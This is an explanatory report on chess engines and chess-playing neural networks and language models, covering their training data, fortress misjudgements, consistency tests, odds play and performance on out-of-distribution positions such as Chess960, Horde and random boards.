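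Here p is the network's probability for a move. The noise η is a random number for each legal move, and these numbers add up to 1. In chess, a few moves usually receive most of the noise. If a move has a probability of 1 percent and receives noise of 0.20, its new probability is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 5.75 percent. The search then examines a move that it might otherwise have ignored. If the move turns out well, the network learns to give it a higher probability.

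The noise affects one move at a time, so it rarely produces a long sequence of strange moves. If a type of position arose only after four unusual choices, each with a 5 percent chance, it would occur in about 1 game in 160,000, or 275 of AlphaZero's 44 million games. If it took eight such choices, the expected number of games would be 0.0017. The real chances vary from move to move, but a plan whose early steps bring no visible benefit can easily be missing from the training games.

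In self-play, a program also faces an opponent that shares its misjudgements. If both copies wrongly evaluate a blocked position as winning for White, neither will find the moves that punish White for entering it. A human such as Nakamura could look for these positions.

### Where Stockfish's training positions come from

Stockfish's first networks learned from millions of positions scored by Stockfish's own search. In 2021 Stockfish's developers switched largely to games from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), whose developers had made them free for anyone to use (*The importance of open data*, 2021). McMonigle's *NNUE training set generation* explains that Leela scored most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14. The rest came from games Stockfish played against itself from randomly generated openings. By 2026 the training set contained hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong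 Leela network.

Stockfish therefore gets much of its judgement, and some of its errors, from Leela, which was trained without human games. Stockfish's *Update default net to nn-b1e55edbea57.nnue*, a developer's note on a later network, mentions repeated reports of the engine misplaying endgames and suggests that weaknesses in Leela's endgame play had entered the training data. The developer retrained the network, skipping more positions whose scores were unlikely to match the result of the game. The new network gained only about one Elo point in long test games, though the retraining also changed the method for adjusting the weights. Fixing an error that matters in only a few games would barely change the average result over ordinary games.

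The developers also leave out some very familiar positions. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023) reproduces the recipe for a network trained in six stages. The second stage skipped the first 12 plies of each game, and the last two skipped the first 28, or 14 moves by each player. Much of the training therefore used positions from after the early opening. Another filter removed positions that probably had only one good move, which a search can usually find without subtle judgement.

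### Chess960 and unbalanced openings

When the developers added Chess960 positions to the training data in 2022, they mixed a large amount of "double Chess960" into the last round of training. In this variant, White and Black each get their own shuffled arrangement, so there are 960 × 960 = 921,600 possible starting positions. Stockfish's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* reports how the new network did against the old one, and the figures for normal chess below are calculated from the wins and losses it reports.

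| Game | Gain in fast games (Elo) | Gain in slower games (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal chess | about 1 | about 3 |
| Chess960 | 30 | 16 |
| Double Chess960 | 55 | 41 |

This comparison is the clearest evidence of what training data contributes. The developers had also changed how training measured errors, but that change applied to all three games and can hardly explain why the gains were so much larger in the shuffled ones. The developers also attributed those gains to the new data.

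The gains were smaller in slower games partly because these produce more draws, which shrink any rating difference. After an adjustment for draws, the advantage in double Chess960 was nearly the same in fast games (97 points) as in slower ones (93), so longer search made up for little of the missing training there. In Chess960 the advantage still fell from 59 points to 44, which might mean that longer search made up for some of it.

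The 2022 note gives no reason for adding Chess960 data beyond its large effect on Chess960 games. Some programmers were already using such positions. In *Games for Training NNUE?*, Whittington described the usual practice as self-play from a very large set of openings or from positions reached by random moves, sometimes with Chess960 added. All of these methods put the program in positions it would not have reached through its own choice of moves.

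The training data also included deliberately unbalanced openings. The first stage of the 2023 recipe used files labelled UHO, for "unbalanced human openings", in which one side starts with a clear advantage. The recipe gives no reason for including them, but one possible benefit is that the network sees more positions where the result is in doubt, since strong engines draw most games from balanced openings.

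Unbalanced openings also have a more practical use in testing, because the developers need far fewer games to tell which of two strong engines is better. They play each opening twice with the colours reversed and compare the combined scores. When Stockfish 17 played version 14 in slower games, 62 percent of these pairs were tied from ordinary three-move openings, compared with 15 percent from unbalanced ones.

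### How much came from search and how much from evaluation?

Stockfish plays its test games without an opening book, from positions the testers supply, so the results measure how well it plays by search and evaluation alone. The table shows the gain over version 7 with three sets of openings, in very fast games.

| Version | Unbalanced openings | Three-move openings | Eight-move openings |
|---|---|---|---|
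| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 231 | 242 | 207 |
| 12 (first with a network) | 406 | 458 | 381 |
| 15 | 628 | 661 | 555 |

The engine improved greatly with every set of openings, so its progress did not depend on one type. The largest gain, 174 to 217 points, came with version 12, which introduced the network. That release contained other changes too, but the four releases before it had together gained only slightly more.

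According to Stockfish's documentation, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network by the time the developers removed it, even though the engine typically searched only about half as many positions a second with the network. If halving the speed lowers the engine's rating by about 70 points, as the tests with extra time and without the updating shortcut both suggest, then the network's better evaluations added roughly 320 points at equal numbers of positions. This estimate is rough because the measurements come from different versions and lengths of game. It suggests that the engine gained more from better evaluations than from eight times as much thinking time.

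The contributions of the search and the network are harder to separate after version 12, since the developers kept improving both. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as much in slower ones. Both versions use networks, so we can't tell from this comparison which part improved more. Improving one part can also help the other, since a more accurate score lets the search discard bad moves sooner, and a deeper search can provide better scores for training the network.

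Gains in Chess960 began before the 2022 change. Stockfish 14, which had a larger network and new training data, was about 90 points stronger than the previous version in fast Chess960 games. Stockfish 16 later won both the Chess960 and double Chess960 events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading competition between programs. These victories show that it handled shuffled positions better than its rivals, but not how close its moves came to perfect play.

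### Engines and humans in 2026

In 2026 Stockfish is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware, and version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. It still misjudges some positions, but to exploit this a human would have to reach one of them without first losing to ordinary tactics. Starting from a shuffled position would probably not help, because the human could no longer use years of memorised openings, while Stockfish has no opening book and has already trained on shuffled positions.

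## Which chess positions still mislead strong engines?

Strong engines still misjudge some positions, which researchers can find by setting up any board they like or by having a computer test hundreds of thousands. Forcing an error in a game is much harder, because the opponent has to reach such a position from the start while the engine chooses half of the moves, and the misjudgement must then lead the engine to play a worse move. Opponents have forced errors from superhuman Go programs, but there is less evidence of this in chess.

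The opponent does have one advantage. An engine heads for positions that it overrates, so it may cooperate in reaching them.

### Why fortresses are hard to see

In a fortress, the side with far less material can hold out. It usually has a wall of blocked pawns and needs only to make safe waiting moves.

In a fortress, an evaluation function that relies mainly on material gives the stronger side a huge advantage. Search normally corrects such errors by finding what happens next, but here the stronger side can't make progress. The search reaches its depth limit with all the extra pieces still on the board, and the evaluation function gives the same huge score. The game will eventually be a draw under the fifty-move rule, but that may be 100 plies away. The stronger side can avoid an earlier draw by repetition if it has enough different moves.

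*This Position BREAKS Stockfish*, a Lichess post, describes a blocked position that neither side could win but that Stockfish 10 scored as 15.8 pawns better for Black. In a game played from that position, with the engine searching 18 plies (nine moves by each side), the score fell to zero only at move 46, after White declined a rook that Black had offered. By then, the fifty-move draw was close enough for the search to reach it.

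### The Penrose position

In 2017 the Penrose Institute, which the physicist Roger Penrose's circle had just set up to study consciousness, published a chess problem with White to move. The institute claimed that people see the solution almost at once while chess computers consistently fail.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | e2 | a6 |
| Queen | none | a5 |
| Rooks | none | a4, b5 |
| Bishops | none | e5, f4, g3 |
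| Pawns | a2, b3, c4, c6 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black has 33 points of material by Shannon's values and White has 4, not counting the kings. But Black's queen, rooks and pawns have no moves, and the black king's only free square is b7, which White's pawn on c6 attacks. Only Black's three bishops can move, and they all move on dark squares. White's king stands on a light square and can always step diagonally to another one, where no bishop can attack it. White's pawns are also on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. White draws by moving the king and loses only by moving a pawn, for example to take a rook, because that frees Black's pieces.

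ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* reports that two engines of the time, Fritz 13 and Houdini 5, put Black ahead by 31.72 and 24.91 pawns respectively, with Houdini searching 34 plies. Both scores are close to the 29-point difference in material.

The problem is not hard for computers in general. A poster in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* pointed out that a program could list every position that the white king and the bishops can reach in about a tenth of a second. There are 25 free light squares for the king and 26 free dark squares for the bishops, so the number of arrangements is at most

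25 × (26 × 25 × 24) / 6 = 65,000

An ordinary search follows sequences of moves, which far outnumber the positions, without first working out which pieces can ever move. Another poster did get a version of Stockfish to show a draw, at a nominal depth of 89, after stepping back and forth through the moves.

The programmer Dann Corbit guessed in the same thread that every strong engine would score the position wrongly but still draw it. White has only three pawn moves that lose, and a search can probably detect the damage. He also thought that code for detecting such fortresses would make an engine weaker overall, because it would take time in every game and help in very few.

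Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses better than earlier versions did, but how it scores this position is unclear. In 2023 tests, a web version of Stockfish still misjudged the position. It recognised the draw when Black had only one bishop, but not when Black had two.

No opponent could force the Penrose position on an engine. Black has three dark-squared bishops in it but starts the game with one, so two black pawns must have promoted to bishops. An engine playing Black would have promoted them to queens and won. To reach the position, it would also have had to shut in its own queen and both rooks.

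### A fortress in a real game

Leela reached a fortress against Stockfish in an engine tournament in April 2025. The Spectator describes a position in which Stockfish, playing White, had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking the king and was about to win another pawn. Stockfish evaluated the position as an essentially certain win. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen on f5, which left White's queen and rooks with no way into Black's position. Stockfish manoeuvred at length, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

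This game is better evidence of a usable weakness than any composed problem, because Stockfish reached the position through its own moves. But Leela gained only a draw from a bad position, had to play at the level of a top engine to do so, and still lost the match. A defender can win from a fortress only if the engine damages its own position while trying to avoid the draw, as Rybka did against Nakamura in 2008.

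### Do ten different players see more than one?

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested whether a varied group of players would solve problems that a single AlphaZero could not. They trained one network to play as ten players, with an extra input that selects the player. One player learned only to win. The other nine also earned a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares, on average, from the teammate most like them. The bonus was multiplied by

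1 − (d / d₀)³

where d is the current difference between the two players and d₀ is the difference the researchers wanted. At half the target, the factor is 0.875. It falls to zero at the target and becomes negative beyond it, which pulls the players back together. Without this limit, a player could earn a large bonus by playing strangely and badly.

All ten players searched each puzzle, and a rule then selected one of them, usually one whose search predicted a good result. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For each position, AlphaZero and the team ran 100 million search passes, and Stockfish 15 had 20 minutes.

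| Puzzles | One AlphaZero | Team's chosen player | At least one of the ten | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 fortresses and similar positions | 45 | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| 15 puzzles chosen to trick engines | 30 | 42 | 53 | 51 |
| 200 hard puzzles from a chess forum | 66 | 78 | 84 | 88 |

The team improved most clearly on the forum puzzles, where it solved about 23 more than the single AlphaZero. On the 15 trick puzzles, it led by fewer than two, and AlphaZero did better when both had only a hundredth of the search (29 percent to the team's 18). On the fortresses, the team led by about two positions, but the player trained only to win did just as well alone, so variety helped least there.

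The team was also stronger in ordinary play, outperforming AlphaZero by 50 Elo points when the researchers picked the best player for each opening.

A second experiment shows why fortresses are so difficult for a learned program. The researchers trained a smaller version of AlphaZero with half of its self-play games starting from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions. Its score on the fortress set rose from 4 to 96 percent. (The starting figure is probably so low because the researchers used a stricter standard for a correct score than in the table.) They then kept 17 of the 53 positions out of training:

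- When they chose the 17 at random, the program scored 88 percent on them, or 15 positions.
- When the 17 were the Penrose position and all its variants, it scored 12 percent, or two positions.

The program could handle a new version of a fortress it had trained on, but it had not learned to recognise fortresses in general. The Penrose variants were still out-of-distribution after it had trained on other fortresses.

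Ordinary engine development has helped too. With the same 20 minutes per position, Stockfish 8 solved 32 percent of the fortress set and Stockfish 15 solved 57 percent. These tests measured only whether the engine's score was close to the true result. As Corbit's remark suggests, an engine can fail such a test and still play the right move.

### Contradictory scores

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so researchers can't directly mark an engine's score right or wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) instead compares pairs of positions that must have the same value. If an engine gives the two positions very different scores, at least one score is wrong.

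In the tests, Leela used 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play. Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The last three columns give the percentage of pairs whose scores differed by more than the stated amount.

| Change to the position | Pairs | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
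| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Pawns move in only one direction, so rotating the board preserves a position's value only if there are no pawns. Castling causes a similar problem for left–right mirroring, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies a mirror test to language models, removed castling rights from 349 of its 500 pairs.

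The recommended-move test is the most relevant to real games because its positions came from games between masters. In one position, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate, so an opponent who reached this position could have won.

Such chances are rare, though. Suppose Leela makes 25 moves in the middle of each game and the large errors are spread evenly. At 0.03 percent, it would make one in about 130 games:

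25 × 0.0003 = 0.0075

The opponent would still have to notice these contradictions, and some would do no harm. With 3,200 visits, fewer than 0.01 percent of recommended moves changed the score by more than 0.5, or fewer than one in 400 games.

Fluri and colleagues found more errors by searching for them deliberately. They started with 1,000 random boards without pawns, then repeatedly combined and altered the ones with the most contradictory scores. With 1,600 visits, the share of score differences above 0.5 rose from 0.05 percent in a random sample to between 0.2 and 0.5 percent. Their method moves pieces to any empty square or replaces them with other pieces, which an opponent can't do during a game.

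Stockfish 15.1 also contradicted itself, and the amount of search greatly affected how often. The researchers gave its network version 81,000 positions per search and its hand-written version 4.1 million, which made each about as strong as Leela. The hand-written version was more consistent at these settings, but limiting it to 81,000 positions raised its rate of large contradictions on rotated boards from 0.4 to 6.9 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the network version. Stockfish 18 can search 81,000 positions in less than a thousandth of a second on the fastest hardware, so these results are weak evidence of how often it would make errors in a serious game.

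Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either study on the newest chess engines. Their percentages describe engines from 2023 or earlier.

### Playing without a queen

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Engines were surprisingly poor at giving odds for a long time. Training games very rarely start with a queen missing, so the network's estimates may be unreliable. The search also assumes that the opponent will reply as well as the engine would. Every move loses against such an opponent, so the search has little basis for choosing a move that a person would find hard to answer.

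*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) introduced a setting that adjusts the engine's predicted chances of a win, draw or loss for the difference in rating between the players. With this setting, Leela played reasonably even without a rook and a knight, but poorly without a bishop. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes further training on games at knight odds, where one side starts without a knight, against an engine that imitated strong human players.

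The third step changed the search. Joshi (2025) found in *Search-contempt* that ordinary Leela got worse at queen odds if it searched for too long. The table shows Leela's win rate against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi's search treats the opponent's moves differently from the engine's own. It explores the opponent's replies normally up to a fixed number of visits, then keeps the proportions between them unchanged. Suppose the limit is 40 visits, and by then 30 have gone to a natural reply that falls into a trap and 10 to a reply that refutes it. If further search gives the engine 0.6 after the natural reply and −0.9 after the refutation, the trap is worth

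0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.9) = 0.225

Ordinary search would visit the refutation more and more often, and the trap's value would drop towards −0.9. The engine would then reject the trap, even though many people would fall into it.

The results against people are striking, even in the 2024 match, played before Joshi published the new search. The percentages below count a draw as half a win.

| Leela's opponents | Leela's handicap | Time per player | Leela's score |
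|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 83% of 18 games |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 75% of 59 games |
| Club players to international masters, November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 71% of 31 games |
| Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 41% of 34 games |

The November games are the best test of chess skill, because the humans had plenty of time and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela played at blitz speed. Leela's opponents averaged a rating of 2166, much weaker than the grandmasters in the blitz games. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs, estimates that at this slower pace an international master rated about 2400 would score evenly against Leela at rook odds. The humans' extra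 time therefore lowered Leela's performance by several hundred rating points.

In a normal game, an opponent gains little from ordinary Leela's weakness at odds, because anyone who has outplayed the engine enough to get a queen ahead hardly needs it to defend badly. The odds version may be easier to exploit because it takes risks that a strong opponent would punish. The Lichess post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives the example of a knight retreat that avoids an exchange. Another engine of Leela's strength would probably exploit the retreat, but people often don't.

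The same post describes Leela choosing unusual pawn structures that people have little experience with. It also favors closed positions, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), because the human often can't see how to make progress without giving back material. Kasparov used closed positions against Fritz in 2003 for much the same reason. In the 2026 challenge, in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight, Xiong was the only player to win more games than he lost at the slightly slower blitz speed, although he had a losing score on his first day. He said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds version beforehand had helped.

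## How well does a chess network play unfamiliar positions without search?

Search can correct a network's errors, so a full engine's results don't show how much its network learned in training. Researchers can find out by switching the search off. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested Leela and AlphaZero this way. Each network scored every legal move once, and the program played the move with the best score. Leela's rating was 440 points lower than with a search of 400 visits, and AlphaZero's was about 480 points lower.

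### A network built to play without search

The same DeepMind team also trained a new network to play without search. It is a transformer, the design behind language models, with 270 million adjustable weights. Stockfish scored each legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, spending 50 milliseconds per move, and the network learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion scores from the position and the move. During a game, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted score.

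This program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95 percent of 10,000 puzzles. It could not have done so by remembering exact positions, because the training data contained only 1.3 percent of the puzzles' starting positions and 14.7 percent of the positions from ordinary games, mostly from the first few moves. But new positions are not necessarily out-of-distribution. The test games were played on the same website one month later and contained the same kinds of position as the training games.

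Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest three reasons. People and programs on Lichess mostly play among themselves, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. And people tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and give the network time to spoil a win. The last problem comes from how the researchers converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning:

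chance of winning = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) percent

Here c is the advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A one-pawn advantage gives a 59 percent chance of winning, and a 13-pawn advantage gives 99.2 percent. The network sorts these chances into 128 equal ranges, and the top range covers everything from a 13-pawn advantage to immediate checkmate. When several moves fell in that range, the program could keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so the program had some help from search in won games.

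How often each position occurs in training also matters. In a smaller experiment, a network trained equally often on all distinct positions solved 83 percent of the puzzles. Another, trained on positions as often as they occur in real games, with common openings repeated many times, solved only 50 percent.

### Positions removed from training

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size on the same games, but removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes. Examples include positions with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. The training set still had about 525 million positions, none of them of these kinds.

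The researchers also trained the network to predict Stockfish's best move directly, out of 1,968 possible combinations of squares and promotions. Unlike DeepMind's program, which considered only legal moves, this network could choose an illegal one, so the researchers could test separately whether its moves were legal and whether they were good.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
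|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
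| Many knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The rules the network had learned clearly carried over to new positions. In the 1,000 puzzles of the removed kinds, it named only four illegal moves. All four moved a pinned piece, which cannot move out of the way because it shields its own king from attack. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually got even this rule right.

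It is harder to tell how well it played. The two sets of puzzles allow the fairest comparison because each puzzle has essentially one good move, whether or not the position is familiar. The network found that move almost equally often in both sets, and it completed the whole solution in 58.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7 percent of the others. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, differences this small could be due to chance.

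The other sets lack this control. A side with three queens often has many ways to win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may not be an error. In the shuffled starting positions, only pawns and knights can move, and players rarely begin by moving a pawn one square, which leaves about 12 realistic moves. A random choice among them would match Stockfish's first choice about 8 percent of the time, so the network's 22.7 percent shows some skill. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 89 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of skill because a random choice would do so about 83 percent of the time.

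The network also seems to rely on familiar first moves in Chess960. It opened with d4 or c4, two pawn moves in the centre, in 72 percent of the starting arrangements. Stockfish chose one of those moves in only 28 percent and varied its first move much more.

The most extreme test used boards where White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights. The network's move was legal on nine boards out of ten, but it was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 percent of the time. Random legal moves would do about as well, since White has roughly 70 of them with nine knights and three rooks.

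### Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games of three kinds, including Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The engine opponents were Stockfish at its five weakest settings and, for Horde, Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants.

| Game | Score against engines | Lichess rating | Lichess games against people | Opponents' average Lichess rating |
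|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 61% | 1550 | 14% | 1572 |
| Chess960 | 36% | 1571 | 57% | 2041 |
| Horde | 15% | 1178 | 76% | 1650 |

The network's Lichess rating for ordinary chess comes from bullet, the fastest kind of game. In ordinary blitz it reached only 1493, far below the 2299 that DeepMind's network reached against programs. Much of this difference may arise because the network names a move directly instead of scoring every legal move. When Ruoss and colleagues compared the two methods in smaller networks, naming a move was about 490 points weaker because it gets far fewer training examples from the same games. Mészáros and colleagues' network also had no protection against repeating a position three times, and it drew 41 percent of its bullet games.

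Against engines, the network's rating was about 180 points lower in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces, than in ordinary chess. Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side before the network took over, so the drop was not just due to bad opening moves. On Lichess, however, the network's ratings in the two games were nearly equal.

The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the opponents. Stockfish searches for its moves in the same way whether or not the pieces are shuffled, so shuffling them mainly handicaps the network. Human opponents also lose their memorised openings and many familiar patterns, so both players get worse and the network's rating hardly changes.

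The explanation is plausible, but the Lichess figures are weak evidence for it. Only 14 percent of the bullet games were against people, so the two ratings come from games against different kinds of opponents. Lichess also rates each form of chess separately. A rating of 1550 in bullet was higher than those of 48.5 percent of players, while 1571 in Chess960 was higher than those of 42.9 percent. The network scored 30 percent in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally suggest a rating of about 1890, but the opponents' ratings may have varied too widely for their average to be useful. The engine results are more reliable, because the network played 500 games of each kind against fixed opponents.

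In Horde, the network made legal moves 96 percent of the time but finished last. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table shows this is the total for both colours.) The researchers think the network did better as Black because it had learned that capturing pieces is good. However, Black won 61 percent of the games the engines played among themselves, so Black's advantage could explain the difference.

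The study's original title emphasised "compositionality", the ability to combine learned rules in new situations. A 2026 version, retitled *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, focuses more on the difference between the network's robust rule-following and its more limited strategy.

### Language models on three kinds of board

General language models such as GPT-5 also learned to play chess, but as a by-product of training on text that includes games and opening guides. Their developers don't publish this text, so outsiders can only estimate which positions were familiar. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) made three groups of 500 positions:

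- **Known openings.** Each position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- **Random moves.** Each side had made ten random legal moves from the normal starting position, and the result was not in the database.
- **Random boards.** A program had put both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name one move. Stockfish then compared its evaluations before and after the move, from the mover's point of view:

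loss = evaluation before − evaluation after

The researchers counted negative losses as zero and capped the loss at ten pawns. An illegal move also counted as ten pawns.

| Model | Illegal: known openings | Illegal: random moves | Illegal: random boards | Loss in pawns: known openings | Loss in pawns: random moves | Loss in pawns: random boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 6.5 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
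| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 0.1 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 0.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |

In the GPT rows, the models wrote each move as a start and target square, while the other rows use standard chess notation. Claude's last figure for illegal moves is partly an artefact, because 200 of its 500 answers for random boards hit a length limit. Without those answers, 54 percent of its moves are illegal.

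Every model did worse at each step away from known games. But on the random boards, much of the average loss reflects broken rules rather than weak play. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the legal moves there lost 5.4 pawns on average, so the total is

0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 5.4 = 8.4 pawns

Illegal moves account for more than three quarters of this. The average loss among legal moves still rose from 0.3 pawns in known openings to 2.9 after random moves and 5.4 on random boards.

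### Were the random boards simply harder?

A model may do worse on random boards because they are unfamiliar, or because they are harder for any player. Pleiss and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by comparing the models with a program that plays random legal moves. In known openings, GPT-5's legal moves worsened its position about a quarter as much as random moves did. On random boards, none of the GPT models with little or no reasoning did better than random play. This comparison accounts for how much a careless move worsens a position, but not for how hard it is to find a good move.

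With two seconds a move, Leela's average loss ranged from 0.04 pawns in one group to 0.54 in another, roughly a 14-fold difference. GPT-5's loss with minimal reasoning was about 16 times as large on random boards as in known openings. A ratio of this size therefore can't show that a model had memorised its chess. Leela's results don't settle the question either, because random boards were probably rare in its own training.

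The researchers consider illegal moves better evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. But the rules are harder to follow when the player to move is in check, because the player must deal with it at once and most otherwise normal moves are illegal. The player to move was in check in 54 percent of the random boards, compared with 0.4 percent of the known openings. Depending on the model, 57 to 97 percent of the illegal moves on random boards came from positions where the player was in check.

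With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 named an illegal move on 22 percent of the random boards where it was in check and on only 1 percent of the others, so almost all of its remaining illegal moves were failures to answer a check. Weaker settings also named illegal moves when they were not in check. In those positions, GPT-4o's rate rose from 33 percent in positions reached by random moves to 52 percent on random boards.

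### What did more reasoning change?

A reasoning model writes text before it answers. It can use this text to work through moves and replies, so it does not play entirely without looking ahead. At the moderate setting, GPT-5 used an average of 3,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on known openings, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 on random boards.

This reduced its average loss by 77, 85 and 65 percent respectively. The percentage reduction was smallest on random boards, so the loss there went from being about 16 times as large as in known openings to about 25 times. Pleiss and colleagues take this, along with the smaller percentage gain per token, as a sign that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised.

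The absolute gains, however, suggest that reasoning helped GPT-5 most where it had the fewest known games to draw on. Reasoning saved about 5.5 pawns a move on random boards, which GPT-5 still played badly, and only 0.4 in known openings, where little was left to gain. It also eliminated illegal moves after random play, in positions that were not in the database.

### Does a low score mean that a model memorised?

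A model may score low on unfamiliar positions for at least three reasons: it stored particular positions, it learned general patterns that don't apply to the new ones, or the new positions are harder. A test has to hold some factor constant to distinguish between these explanations.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, kept the network's design constant and changed its training. A small language model trained on 13 million puzzle positions found 82 percent of the correct moves in checkmate puzzles. The same design, trained on about 55,000 positions from Stockfish's games, found 2 percent, and only 28 percent of its moves were legal. None of the test positions were in the first model's training data, so it had not memorized the answers. But it had trained on puzzles, like those in the test, and on about 240 times as many positions as the second model, so the experiment can't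 show how much each difference contributed to its lead.

*Beyond Accuracy* controlled for difficulty with the rotation test that Fluri and colleagues had used on Leela, since rotating a pawnless position by 180 degrees makes it no harder to play. Six models, including GPT-5.1, evaluated 500 pairs of original and rotated positions. Even the most consistent model scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6 percent of pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal. Their evaluations clearly depended on the pieces' absolute location on the board or on how the text described them. This is a failure to generalise, but a model could fail this way without having stored any particular game, for instance if it had learned that White's pieces usually start near the first rank.

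*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti) tests habit directly by keeping the positions the same and changing the rules. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up pieces on the neighbouring squares. The study used 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a serious blunder in atomic chess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning reduced the difference but did not remove it.

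Some of this difference arises because the positions were selected so that the atomic version of each one contains a tempting blunder. But in some cases, a model's written reasoning correctly explained why a move would fail under atomic rules, and the model then played it anyway. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this well, since the model had already found the problem. The difference was not visible in an unfiltered set of positions, so habits from ordinary chess seem to hurt mainly where the two games require different moves.

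### Newer language models

Language models have become much better at ordinary chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was rated 758 at its low reasoning setting. In November 2026, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent leaderboard, listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Between 98 and 100 percent of their moves were legal at the first attempt. The two sources use different rating scales, and the leaderboard ratings for Gemini and Claude are based on only 13 and 11 games.

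On the same leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 1866 with medium reasoning and 328 with minimal reasoning, which is below the 400 assigned to a program that moves at random. Pleiss and colleagues tested it at the minimal setting, so their results for Gemini are weak evidence of how it would handle random boards with more reasoning.

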